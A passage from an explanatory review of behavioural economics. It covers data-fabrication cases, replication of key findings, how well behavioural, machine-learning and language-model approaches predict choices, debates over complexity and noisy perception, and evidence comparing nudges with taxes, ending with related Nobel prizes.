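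Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School, had been responsible for the data from the laboratory experiment. In 2023 Data Colada reported a separate problem with these data, arguing that someone had moved rows from one group to the other. It raised similar concerns about three of her other papers. Harvard's investigation found that Gino had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in all four papers, and the university revoked her tenure in May 2025.

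Gino denies ever falsifying data. She sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million in 2023. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed her defamation claims but let her pursue a claim that Harvard had broken its contract with her. The judge did not rule on whether she had falsified data.

Thaler and Imas write that researchers are less likely to fudge data if they know that others will repeat their work, and they say the known fabrications were in psychology papers on topics "at least adjacent to behavioral economics". That distinction slightly understates their own field's involvement, given Ariely's job title and the attention that governments paid to the result. The prospect of replication also didn't prevent the fabrication of the insurance data, which went unchallenged for eight years, partly because outsiders can't easily repeat an experiment inside a company. The problem came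 to light within about a year of the file becoming public, which is a strong argument for releasing data when a paper first appears.

### Where the main findings stand

| Finding | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reversals | Robust | Confirmed by economists who set out to disprove them |
| Prospect theory's patterns of risky choice | Robust | Most held in 19 countries, though usually with smaller effects |
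| Rejection of low ultimatum offers | Robust | Repeated in many countries; much rarer at very high stakes |
| Gap between selling and buying prices | Robust, but its cause is disputed | Training often removes it for mugs |
| Loss aversion | Smaller than first reported | λ nearer 1.7 than 2.25 for a typical person; weak or absent for small sums |
| Automatic enrolment in pensions | Smaller than first reported | Large rise in participation, modest rise in long-run saving |
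| Nudges by letter or email | Smaller than first reported | Average gain of 1.4 percentage points in two nudge units' trials |
| Bonuses that workers can lose | Smaller than first reported | Clear effect in laboratories, almost none in workplaces |
| Expectations as reference points | Disputed | Mixed results and a near miss in replication |
| Choice overload | Disputed | Average near zero, with large effects in both directions |
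| Lower ultimatum offers from people who earned the role | Disputed | Absent in three later experiments |
| Ego depletion | Failed | Close to zero in two tests across many laboratories |
| Money priming and slower walking after words about old age | Failed | No detectable effect in preregistered or automatically timed tests |
| Signing at the top of a form | Failed | No effect in six new experiments; original paper retracted |

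## Which models predict new choices best

An anomaly can replicate well without helping to predict new choices. Researchers have tested predictions most thoroughly on choices between gambles. In these tests, prospect theory and other behavioural models usually outperform expected utility at predicting choices they were not fitted to, though by how much depends heavily on the test. The most accurate models now combine behavioural theory with machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data.

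### How much of the predictable variation a model captures

No model can predict perfectly, because people give different answers to the same question. A large error may therefore mean that the model is bad or that the question is hard. To separate the two, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure they call completeness:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

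The naive error is the error of a simple guess. The best achievable error is the error that remains when each person is predicted to give the average answer to the question. With enough answers to each question, no rule that makes the same prediction for everyone can do better.

They applied this to 8,906 valuations by 179 students in Zurich of 50 gambles, each with two possible outcomes. The naive guess was the gamble's average payout. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the valuations and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every valuation had been used in a test.

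| Prediction | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout of the gamble | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer to the same gamble | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory, the calculation is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23, or 95%. Expected utility barely improves on the naive guess because a single utility curve can't describe people who are both fond of long shots and cautious about likely gains. The best-fitting curve was almost a straight line. However, the test used new answers to the same 50 gambles, which are easier to predict than answers to new gambles.

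For games, Fudenberg and colleagues tested the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of the level-k model in which players think the others are a mixture of less sophisticated types. People chose one of three actions in games they had not seen before, so random guessing would be wrong two-thirds of the time. In one set of games, the model was wrong 49% of the time and the lowest achievable error rate was 41%, so it made 68% of the possible improvement over guessing. That share was 97% in games where one action was clearly the best reply to a random opponent. In both sets, the model predicted the action that a level-1 player would choose.

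Behavioural models can also predict poorly. When people tried to imitate a series of coin flips, the best model of their mistakes was only 24% complete.

### Could prospect theory fit anything?

Prospect theory might score 95% because it describes people correctly or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang's *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* tests this flexibility with 1,000 sets of invented valuations. These were random, except that each value had to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and a better gamble had to get a higher value. A model's restrictiveness is its average error on the invented data divided by the error of the naive guess. A score of 0 means the model fits anything, and a score of 1 means it fits the invented data no better than the naive guess.

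Prospect theory scored only 0.28, which means it would have fit almost any orderly pattern of choices by the students well. Disappointment aversion, a rival model in which people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes, scored 0.47 but was only 27% complete on the real data.

Prospect theory's low restrictiveness score partly reflects the simple gambles used. It scored 0.57 for gambles with three outcomes and 0.83 for gambles with six, so a good fit to the six-outcome gambles would be more impressive. The cognitive hierarchy and two similar models of games scored at least 0.97, so flexibility can't explain their success. In prospect theory, the parameter that bends the probability weighting curve improves predictions a lot relative to the flexibility it adds, while one that raises or lowers the whole curve mostly adds flexibility.

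A stricter test is to predict choices without fitting the theories to them. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, used plausible parameter values from earlier studies to predict the Zurich students' valuations of gains. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility kept 85% and disappointment aversion kept 3%. Expected utility kept the largest share, but its fitted completeness was lower than prospect theory's to begin with. Prospect theory still predicted better than both rivals, and with its parameters fixed in this way it was no longer the more permissive theory, so this result is better evidence for it than the 95% figure.

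### New people and new gambles

A model fitted to Swiss students' choices may predict other people's choices poorly. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared expected utility and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods, using valuations of gambles from 44 groups of people. One of these methods, a random forest, sorts gambles with many series of yes-or-no questions and averages the resulting predictions.

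When the models were trained and tested on the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margins were small. On average, prospect theory's typical error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger. The gap is much narrower than 95% against 11%, partly because these errors include the disagreement between people that no model can predict.

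The ranking changed when the models were trained on one group and tested on another. Each model's relative error is its error divided by the smallest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted to the new group. In the middle 90% of cases, relative error ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest often predicted well but occasionally made very large errors.

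Most of the trouble came from new gambles, since the methods carried over about equally well in data from 30 countries where people had valued almost exactly the same gambles. Suppose the only training example is a person who values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained on it would also predict $3 for a gamble that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, even though that gamble pays at least $10. An expected-utility model fitted to the same example predicts about $10.90. Someone forecasting the response to a new kind of insurance policy needs a model that can predict choices unlike those it was fitted to, even if another model fits last year's policies slightly better.

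### Open prediction contests

Researchers can also invite anyone to predict choices that only the organisers have seen. The psychologist Ido Erev and colleagues ran such a contest in 2015 and another in 2018, which Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) describe in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*. In 2018 they published people's choices in 210 problems, including 14 classic anomalies such as Allais's and Ellsberg's, and asked entrants to predict the choices in 60 new ones. Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted a model.

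The organisers offered entrants a model called BEAST as a starting point. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) explains that a person in this model estimates each gamble's average payout, then adds the average of a few imagined draws and some random error. When imagining a draw, the person may follow the real odds, treat all outcomes as equally likely, consider only whether the result is a gain or a loss, or lean towards the worst case. The model doesn't use prospect theory's value function or its probability weights.

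The organisers scored each entry by how many people you would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the entry did. The winning entry, which fed BEAST's predictions and the psychological ideas behind them into a machine-learning program, scored 23.7. An entry based on BEAST with no machine learning came second with 22.7. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2.

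Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with older theories on problems where people received no feedback. BEAST scored 15.2, and the better of two versions of prospect theory scored 7.2. BEAST had an advantage because its creators helped run the contest and choose the type of problem. But entrants could use any theory, and all seven teams that combined theory with machine learning chose BEAST or a close variant.

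### Ranking theories with 10,000 problems

Machine learning was at a disadvantage with only 210 problems to learn from. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices online in about 13,000 problems and analysed 9,831 of them in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They used neural networks, which are flexible programs that learn from examples, to find the best possible version of each type of theory. For expected utility, the network could learn any utility curve but had to multiply the utilities by the true probabilities. They tested each version on about 1,000 problems they had not used to train the networks.

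| Type of theory | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, best curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, best curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of the two | 84.2% |
| Network with no restrictions | 84.8% |

Prospect theory leads expected utility by less than one percentage point here. It helped expected utility that its curve applied to gains and losses rather than total wealth and could treat the two differently. Predicting which gamble most people prefer is also easier than predicting how much they value each one. Still, once expected utility has a reference point and a well-chosen curve, probability weighting adds little in these problems. The network's probability weighting was also much milder than usual.

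None of the 21 other published theories Peterson and colleagues tried predicted choices better than prospect theory. The unrestricted network did better because the value it gave one gamble could depend on the other gamble on offer, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows. The mixture model captures most of that improvement in a form people can understand. It switches between two utility curves and two weighting curves according to the problem. One utility curve is loss-averse and the other treats gains and losses alike. One weighting curve inflates small probabilities and the other leaves probabilities unchanged. Perhaps each theory is roughly right about a different set of problems.

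Some of what the network learned may have been participants' carelessness. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on either online or laboratory choices did poorly on the other kind. When one gamble was plainly better than the other, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split than those made in laboratories. Thomas and colleagues took a network trained on laboratory data and assumed that some online participants guessed and the rest made extra random errors. This accounted for more than half of the gap. A larger sample would not correct for this inattention.

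Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* that the combination of theory and machine learning that won the 2018 contest also beat neural networks and dozens of behavioural models on two large datasets. It also predicted choices well in new experiments. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games and found that a neural network predicted them better than the leading theories.

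### Centaur and simulated subjects

In October 2024 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment in ordinary words, Centaur predicts what a participant will do. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did, and also worked when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task.

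Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but critics reject this claim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and could in principle learn data unrelated to people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same answers in different ways. Both points seem right, but Friedman would not have been troubled by either, because he cared only whether a theory predicts. Andrews and colleagues raised the more practical worry that a flexible model can fail without warning on choices unlike those it has learned from.

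Some researchers run experiments on language models instead of people. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played a simulated gambling game in the role of a rich or a poor person, and its behaviour differed between the roles in the way prospect theory predicts. The paper acknowledges that the model may have been reproducing stereotypes. The model's training text also contains decades of writing about prospect theory, so the experiment can't test the theory independently. Risk-taking hardly overlapped between two of the roles (d = 4.15), whereas real groups of people overlap far more.

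Language models can also be too rational. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that an older model, GPT-4o, usually picked the more likely outcome in a betting task, but barely changed its stake as the odds improved from 6:4 to 9:1. Newer models reason better, which could make them worse substitutes for people, who make mistakes.

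A safer use of language models is to classify people's explanations of their choices, as Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) did for risky choices in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*. The reasons the models identified implied the person's actual choice 95% of the time. People's reasons varied more with the problem than from one person to another, which fits the mixture model better than it fits a single formula with a fixed λ for each person.

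### Noisy perception

Some newer theories offer explanations for why the anomalies arise. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford (2021) assume that people perceive amounts of money imprecisely, much as they do brightness or weight. The person in their model wants only to win as much as possible on average. Because a first impression may be wrong, the person uses Bayes' rule to adjust it towards the amounts that usually come up. As a result, unusually large amounts seem smaller than they are, and unusually small ones seem larger.

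This compresses the ratio between any two amounts. Suppose a real ratio of R feels like R^0.8. An even chance of winning X is worth taking over a sure $10 if X is at least twice as large. But X feels twice as large only when the real ratio is 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.38, so the person rejects the gamble unless X is at least $23.80 and appears risk-averse. With losses, the same compression makes losing $20 feel less than twice as bad as losing $10, so the person prefers an even chance of losing $20 to a sure loss of $10.

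The person asks for 2.38 times the sure amount whether it is $10 or $10,000, because only the ratio matters. The model therefore avoids Rabin's problem, in which ordinary caution over small bets implied absurd caution over large ones. Random errors in perception also explain why people often answer the same question differently on another day. Prospect theory's formulas do not explain this.

### Gambles without risk

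If the patterns come from difficulty in judging value, they should also appear when there is no risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this using "mirrors" of lotteries. For example, a lottery might have 100 boxes, 10 containing $25 and the rest empty, and pay the contents of one box drawn at random. Its mirror pays one-hundredth of the total in all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. A mirror has a correct value that neither attitudes to risk nor the weighting of probabilities can affect.

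People nevertheless overvalued mirrors of long shots and undervalued mirrors of likely gains, as they do with lotteries. They also appeared loss-averse about mirrors in which they could not lose money. These patterns were often as strong as for lotteries, and people who showed them for mirrors tended to show them for lotteries too. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour that prospect theory describes comes from mistakes caused by complexity.

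Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reanalysed his data and attributed his results to a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants had made errors on questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. This group also valued a plainly better option below a worse one 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. People who mistake a mirror for a lottery would be likely to value it like one, and the other quarter mostly valued the mirrors correctly. The blog Data Colada added that his paper does not explain how complexity produces these particular patterns.

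Oprea replied that his critics had overstated the confusion and relied too much on medians. Suppose 60% of people value a mirror correctly, 30% err in the direction prospect theory predicts and 10% err in the other. The median is correct, but errors in the predicted direction are three times as common. He reports a clear imbalance of this kind even among the participants who had made no comprehension errors. In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, he denied having rejected prospect theory. He said the theory may describe the choices well, and that the open question is what causes them.

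The critics have shown that mirrors and lotteries are not equivalent for people who understand the task, so the strongest version of the claim looks wrong. But dropping everyone who made an error also removes the people most likely to struggle with complexity, so we can't tell from the remaining quarter how much complexity matters for the rest. And even identical choices over mirrors and lotteries would not prove that the lottery choices are mistakes, because a real attitude to risk could produce the same pattern. Complexity probably explains part of prospect theory's success, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

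### Whether such people are rational

The person in Khaw, Li and Woodford's model is rational in the sense that they make the best possible use of what they perceive. But their choices violate expected utility, and they win less on average than someone who sees the amounts exactly. This is close to what Simon meant by bounded rationality, with the addition of the optimisation that his critics found lacking in his account. Oprea's participants are harder to defend as rational, since anyone who values a certain $2.50 at $4 has made a mistake by their own standards.

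Anyone who wants to help people choose better needs to know whether their choices reflect their tastes or difficulty working out what the options are worth. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14. If they enjoy long shots, there is nothing to correct, but if they found it hard to work out what the chance was worth, a clearer description should lower the figure. The Allais experiments give some support to the second explanation, because far fewer people made the paradoxical choices when Conlisk split the gamble into simple steps.

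## Nudges compared with taxes and regulation

A clearer description of the odds may be enough to help someone who misjudges a gamble. Clearer information does much less to reduce pollution, because drivers who know how much carbon dioxide their cars emit still don't pay for the damage. Governments can tax petrol or set standards for cars, and behavioural scientists disagree about whether nudges help such policies or hinder them.

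### The individual or the system

The psychologist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein had supported nudging for years before they criticised it in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023). The paper distinguishes two approaches to social problems. In the i-frame, policymakers help individuals to behave better within the existing system. In the s-frame, they change the system through taxes, laws and institutions. For pensions, an i-frame policy is automatic enrolment, which employees can leave. Australia has an s-frame policy that requires employers to pay 12% of wages into a pension.

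*The i-frame and the s-frame* describes the results of policies aimed at individuals as disappointing, which fits the small average effects in the nudge units' records. Its more serious charge is that these policies have drawn attention and support away from changes to the system. That shift suits some industries. The oil company BP popularised the personal "carbon footprint" in the 2000s with an online calculator that let people estimate theirs. Packaging and drinks companies helped to found Keep America Beautiful, which urged people not to litter, while the industry fought bottle-deposit laws. Chater and Loewenstein think behavioural scientists have unwittingly helped such campaigns.

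Nudges and regulation can work together. Britain's pension law, which requires every employer to enrol its staff, grew out of research on why individuals fail to sign up. But we can't tell from this one case whether nudges usually help or hinder stronger policies.

### Whether nudges reduce support for taxes

Thaler had answered an earlier version of the charge in a 2017 blog post. He wrote that he could not "rule out the possibility that someone actually holds" the view that nudges can replace other policies, but his critics had cited only an opinion article by Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* describes how Loewenstein and two colleagues then designed experiments to find out whether people hold that view.

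Researchers asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. When the tax was the only option, 70% supported it. When people could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in a renewable-energy plan by default, 55% supported the tax, although they were free to choose both. In a later experiment, which stressed the cost of the tax, the green nudge reduced support for the tax from 45% to 26%. A pension nudge offered alongside the same tax made no difference to that support, so the drop was not just due to reluctance to pick two policies.

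Experts responded in a similar way. The researchers asked 321 graduates of a public policy school about the carbon tax and the green nudge. Of those who considered the tax first, 76% supported it, compared with 59% of those who considered the nudge first. In the last experiment, 60% supported the tax when the nudge came first, but 72% did when the researchers added that the nudge would have little effect on emissions. Support for the nudge hardly changed.

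These choices suggest that people overestimate what nudges can achieve, and that accurate information largely solves the problem. But the choices were hypothetical, and they don't show that any government has dropped a tax because it had a nudge.

Thaler and Sunstein don't recommend replacing taxes and regulation with nudges. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2021 edition of their book *Nudge* for the view that nudges are too weak to replace taxes completely. From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and during that time the government adopted much stricter fuel standards for cars.

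### Home energy reports

The company Opower designed letters that utilities send to households. Each letter compares the household's energy use with that of about 100 neighbours in homes of similar size and suggests ways to save. The letters are a good test of what a nudge can do at scale. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) gathered the results of 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households, or about one in twelve in the United States.

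The reports reduced electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26% at the next 101. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the early sites to predict the later results, allowing for differences such as electric heating and swimming pools. His predictions were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, or between a third and a half of the true effect.

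The early sites were unusually favourable, although every trial was sound and nobody had hidden any failures. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Utilities also tended to start with their heaviest users, who had more to cut, and later extended the programme to everyone else. An even earlier study, in which researchers hung notices on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, had found effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites. Repeating a trial is therefore not enough to predict its effect elsewhere if the places that volunteer for it differ from the rest.

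The savings last longer than many people expected. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, followed 234,000 households at three sites. At first, people cut their energy use within days of receiving a report and then slipped back, but this cycle weakened as more reports came. After about two years, the utilities stopped sending reports to some households, chosen at random. Those households' savings shrank by only 10% to 20% a year. Households that kept getting reports saved 50% to 60% more than those whose reports stopped.

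Regulators had typically assumed that savings would end when the letters stopped. On that assumption, the programmes would have saved electricity worth $41 to $63 per household over four to five years, but they actually saved $100 to $149. ACEEE's *Home Energy Reports Deliver Real Savings* (2026), a summary of evaluations from 2016 to 2025, finds that the reports still change behaviour at roughly the same rate as at the start. ACEEE promotes energy efficiency and collected no new data for its review.

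### What households would pay for the reports

The saving on a household's bill can overstate how much it benefits from the reports, because someone may have turned down the heating and been cold, or spent a weekend insulating the loft. Allcott and Kessler (2016), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, therefore asked households what the reports were worth to them. They worked with a utility in New York State that sent reports to about 10,000 gas customers for a winter and then offered them choices between cheques and another winter of reports. For example, a household that preferred four more reports and $9 to a cheque for $10 valued the reports at $1 or more.

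The final results, in J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, show that the average household would pay about $2.80 for the reports and one in five would pay at least $9. But 34% would rather not get them even for free. Reminding people that the reports compared them with their neighbours lowered the average value by $0.69, and heavy energy users were more likely to feel pressured or guilty.

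Households gave up about $2.10 in money, time, comfort and peace of mind to save energy. After accounting for this loss as well as the programme's cost and the benefits to others, the researchers estimated a net gain of $0.77 per household. The usual method, which compares the energy saved with the cost of the programme, would have overstated the gain almost fourfold.

### Converting nudges into price changes

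Whether a saving of 1% or 5% counts as small depends on what else would achieve it. List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, collected 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and prices in five markets. For each market they calculated a price equivalent, the tax or subsidy that would change behaviour as much as the average nudge does:

price equivalent = effect of the nudge / price elasticity

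The elasticity is the percentage by which demand changes when the price changes by 1%. The average electricity nudge cuts use by 4.75%, and the average elasticity is 0.45, so a price increase of 4.75 / 0.45, or about 11%, would cut use by the same amount.

| Market | Effect of the average nudge | Elasticity | Price equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.75% less | 0.45 | 11% tax |
| Water | 6.5% less | 0.38 | 17% tax |
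| Cigarettes | about 14% less | 0.49 | 28% tax |
| Alcohol | 19% less | 0.57 | 34% tax |
| Flu vaccination | 35% more | 0.33 | subsidy of about 100% |

Harford (2026), in *Nudge or tax?*, pairs a 4% cut in electricity use, which is the median effect, with the 11% price rise, which comes from the mean. Together, these figures would imply an elasticity of 4 / 11, or 0.36. Harford also presents the cigarette and alcohol figures as results for the best nudges, but they are averages too. The best type of electricity nudge, comparisons with other households, has an average effect of 7.2%, equivalent to a 16% price rise.

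Opower's trials produced a smaller average saving of 1.3%, which at the same elasticity is what a tax of only 3% would achieve. The 4.75% figure comes from 35 estimates, some of which cover other methods such as real-time energy displays, and the smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The 3% figure is the better guide for a government planning to send letters to millions of homes.

The flu and alcohol rows also need caution. The flu result uses only nine estimates of how people respond to price. Most of the alcohol studies tested brief interventions, typically a short talk or personal feedback for heavy drinkers. These cost an average of $57 per person, so they have little in common with a reworded letter.

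List and colleagues found signs of publication bias for electricity, cigarettes and flu vaccination. They corrected for it by giving each non-significant nudge result 1.64 times the weight of a significant one, and most of their estimates hardly changed. This correction is mild, since DellaVigna and Linos estimated that significant results from nudge trials were ten times as likely to be published as non-significant ones. The 2026 review of climate studies found an average effect of about zero after correcting for publication bias. The true price equivalents are probably lower than those in the table, but it is hard to say by how much.

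### Benefit per dollar and total benefit

Nudges changed behaviour more per dollar than taxes or subsidies did in all five markets. But for taxes, this comparison counts the money consumers pay as a cost, even though the government can spend it or give it back. List and colleagues therefore also estimated welfare, which is the dollar value of the benefits to everyone minus the costs.

| Market | Benefit per $1 spent on the nudge | Total yearly gain, nudge | Total yearly gain, best tax or subsidy |
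|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, per household | $2.03 | $104 | $744 |
| Water, per household | $2.33 | $23 | $26 |
| Alcohol, per drinker | $4.38 | $196 | $278 |
| Cigarettes, per smoker | $19.95 | $104 | $69 |
| Flu vaccination, per person | $62.14 | $28 | $61 |

A nudge can be excellent value for money and still achieve less than a tax, because a government can raise a tax as high as the problem requires but can't make a nudge, such as a letter, ten times as persuasive. Harford compares nudges to draught excluders, which repay their cost many times over but don't warm a house as much as double glazing. In electricity, the best tax produces about seven times the total gain of the nudge, and adding the nudge to that tax raises the gain by only $2.

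The sevenfold figure is fragile because it depends on the effect of a price rise much larger than those economists usually observe. The best tax would add 20 cents per kilowatt-hour to a price of 13 cents, which would cut electricity use by about 69% at an elasticity of 0.45.

Nearly all of the tax reflects climate damage, which List and colleagues put at $181 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or 19 cents per kilowatt-hour. Those figures imply emissions of about 1.05 kg per kilowatt-hour, which is typical of a coal plant, but the American average is below 0.4 kg. Using the average in their formula reduces the best tax to about 8 cents and its advantage over the nudge to roughly three to one.

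The totals for nudges are also too high, because the formula doesn't subtract the cost of running them, which averages $54 a household for electricity. Allcott and Kessler's figure of $0.77 is for gas rather than electricity and covers only a second winter of reports, but it suggests that $104 a year is far too high for a letter about energy use.

Cigarettes are the only market where the nudge did better than the tax, and that result assumes there is no existing tax. American smokers already pay about $3.01 a pack in tax, almost the same as the $3.00 that List and colleagues consider best. With that tax in place, they estimate that another nudge would reduce welfare by about $6 per smoker a year, because it would push smoking below the best level and reduce tax revenue.

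Few politicians would propose a 20-cent electricity tax. Matthias Rodemeier, who co-wrote the paper, told Harford that even an 11% price rise would be hard to sell to the public. A government short of money may do best with nudges, as Harford argues, while one with limited time and political support should use them for a few large reforms. Price incentives don't always work either. Denmark's pension subsidies barely raised saving, so the choice of policy has to depend on the market.

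### When the average effect is misleading

A nudge can move the average person in the right direction and still do harm. Suppose a careless shopper overvalues a pack of sugary drinks by $2, while a careful one values it correctly. The harm from a mistake grows roughly with the square of its size, because doubling the mistake roughly doubles both the number of bad purchases and the average loss on each.

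| Policy | Careless shopper's error | Careful shopper's error | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$2 | $0 | 4 |
| Label that only the careful shopper heeds | +$2 | −$1 | 5 |
| Label that only the careless shopper heeds | +$1 | $0 | 1 |
| Tax of $1 | +$1 | −$1 | 2 |

One label leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing, and the other leads to a better outcome than the tax. A trial that measured only the average valuation would not detect this difference, because both labels reduce that average by 50 cents.

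Allcott and colleagues looked for this problem in two online experiments, one on health labels for sugary drinks and one on fuel-economy labels for cars. The drink labels reduced what people would pay for a 12-pack by an average of $0.43, about 11% of the combined cost of their mistakes and the harm to others. The effect varied widely and was smaller for people who made larger mistakes. Graphic warnings had just over a third of the effect on people who said they "definitely" drank too much that they had on everyone else.

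The researchers estimate that, without a tax, the drink labels slightly increased welfare and the car labels slightly reduced it, and that with the best possible tax in place, both reduced it. Such a tax already brings total purchases to the right level, so a label can only change who buys, and these labels mostly changed the wrong people's choices. The car choices were hypothetical and the exact numbers are unlikely to hold elsewhere, but the point about averages applies to any nudge.

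Allcott and colleagues also criticised an earlier version of the price-equivalent study, *Judging Nudging*, for assuming that a nudge corrects the same share of each person's mistake. The 2026 version keeps that assumption but also tests a share well below 100%, and taxes then beat nudges in all five markets, including cigarettes.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

All these welfare figures depend on someone's judgement of what people should have chosen. In the car experiment, the researchers calculated each person's fuel costs from their own answers about driving and counted any departure from those costs as a mistake. For drinks, they inferred mistakes from survey questions about nutrition and self-control, which requires stronger assumptions. List and colleagues assume in their main results that whatever a nudge changes was a mistake. If a warning makes smokers cut down by 14%,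 they assume the smokers would not have wanted those cigarettes had they thought clearly.

But a warning can also work by making people feel bad. Allcott and Kessler cite the economist Edward Glaeser, who argued in 2006 that many nudges are in effect emotional taxes, which make people worse off and raise no revenue. The drinks experiment gives his argument some support. People said they would pay about $1 to avoid graphic warnings on a 12-pack, but would pay $2 to have a nutrition label. Of those who wanted to avoid the warnings, a large minority said they didn't need the government to tell them what to drink.

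Thaler and Sunstein's approach, which they call libertarian paternalism, steers people towards what they would themselves judge better and leaves them free to refuse. They point out that some steering is unavoidable, since a pension form must have some default and a cafeteria has to put some dish first. That is a good defence of defaults, but a weaker one of letters and warnings, which a government can choose not to issue. The economist Robert Sugden objects more fundamentally that people may have no settled preferences underneath their mistakes for a nudge to serve, and preference reversals make this objection hard to dismiss.

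The charge of paternalism matters much more in some markets than in others. Nearly all of the proposed electricity tax covers harm to other people, so it would make sense even if consumers never made a mistake. For cigarettes, List and colleagues put the harm to others at $0.68 a pack. The rest of their $3.00 tax is based on the assumption that smokers would smoke less if they chose well. An economist who rejects that assumption would support a tax of less than a quarter of what American smokers pay now.

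## Standing within economics: prizes, textbooks and critics

Behavioural economics now has its own courses, textbooks and Nobel prizes, but the rational-choice model still dominates introductory teaching and central banks' models. Some economists doubt that smokers are making a mistake, and some prominent theorists think behavioural economics has claimed too much.

Sweden's central bank founded the economics prize in 1968, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences chooses the winners. Each year the Academy publishes a short citation describing the work it chose to honour.

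| Year | Winner | What the citation credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Herbert Simon | "pioneering research into the decision-making process within economic organizations" |
| 1988 | Maurice Allais | "pioneering contributions to the theory of markets and efficient utilization of resources" |
| 2002 | Daniel Kahneman | bringing psychological research into economics, especially on judgement and decisions under uncertainty |
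| 2002 | Vernon Smith | establishing laboratory experiments as a tool of economics, especially for studying market mechanisms |
| 2013 | Eugene Fama, Lars Peter Hansen, Robert Shiller | "empirical analysis of asset prices" |
| 2017 | Richard Thaler | "contributions to behavioural economics" |
| 2026 | Robert Hall, Michael Woodford | "microeconomic foundations of macroeconomic stabilisation" |

### Simon and Allais

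Simon won the 1978 economics prize for his work on firms. His 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* replaced the all-knowing, profit-maximising owner with a group of managers who each have limited information and look for acceptable solutions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1978), in *Studies of Decision-Making Lead to Prize in Economics*, called his theories "less elegant" than profit maximisation and less suited to analysing the economy as a whole, but better for understanding and prediction in a number of areas. In his *Award ceremony speech*, Sune Carlson compared traditional economists to the geographer in *The Little Prince*, who is too busy writing about rivers to go out and look for any.

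Allais, the best-known early critic of expected utility, won the 1988 economics prize for theorems about markets in which people have consistent preferences. The Allais paradox had by then helped to inspire prospect theory, but the citation on the Nobel website's page *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel 1988* covers only his work on markets and resources. In his prize lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science*, Allais (1988) recalled that the Academy had singled out two of his books from the 1940s. The first proved that every equilibrium of a market economy is efficient and that every efficient state is an equilibrium.

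Allais used part of the lecture to defend his paradox, which he called "paradoxical in appearance only". In 1952 he had surveyed about a hundred people well trained in probability, so that nobody could blame their answers on ignorance. He did not analyse the answers thoroughly until the mid-1970s, when he found that expected utility could not account for any respondent's choices.

### Two prizes for both sides

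In 2002 the Academy honoured Kahneman for showing how individuals depart from the standard model, and Smith for a method that had produced some of the best evidence for that model's predictions about markets. The Academy's *Press release* (2002) also credited Smith with "wind-tunnel tests", in which researchers try out a new market design, such as one for electricity, in a laboratory before anyone uses it.

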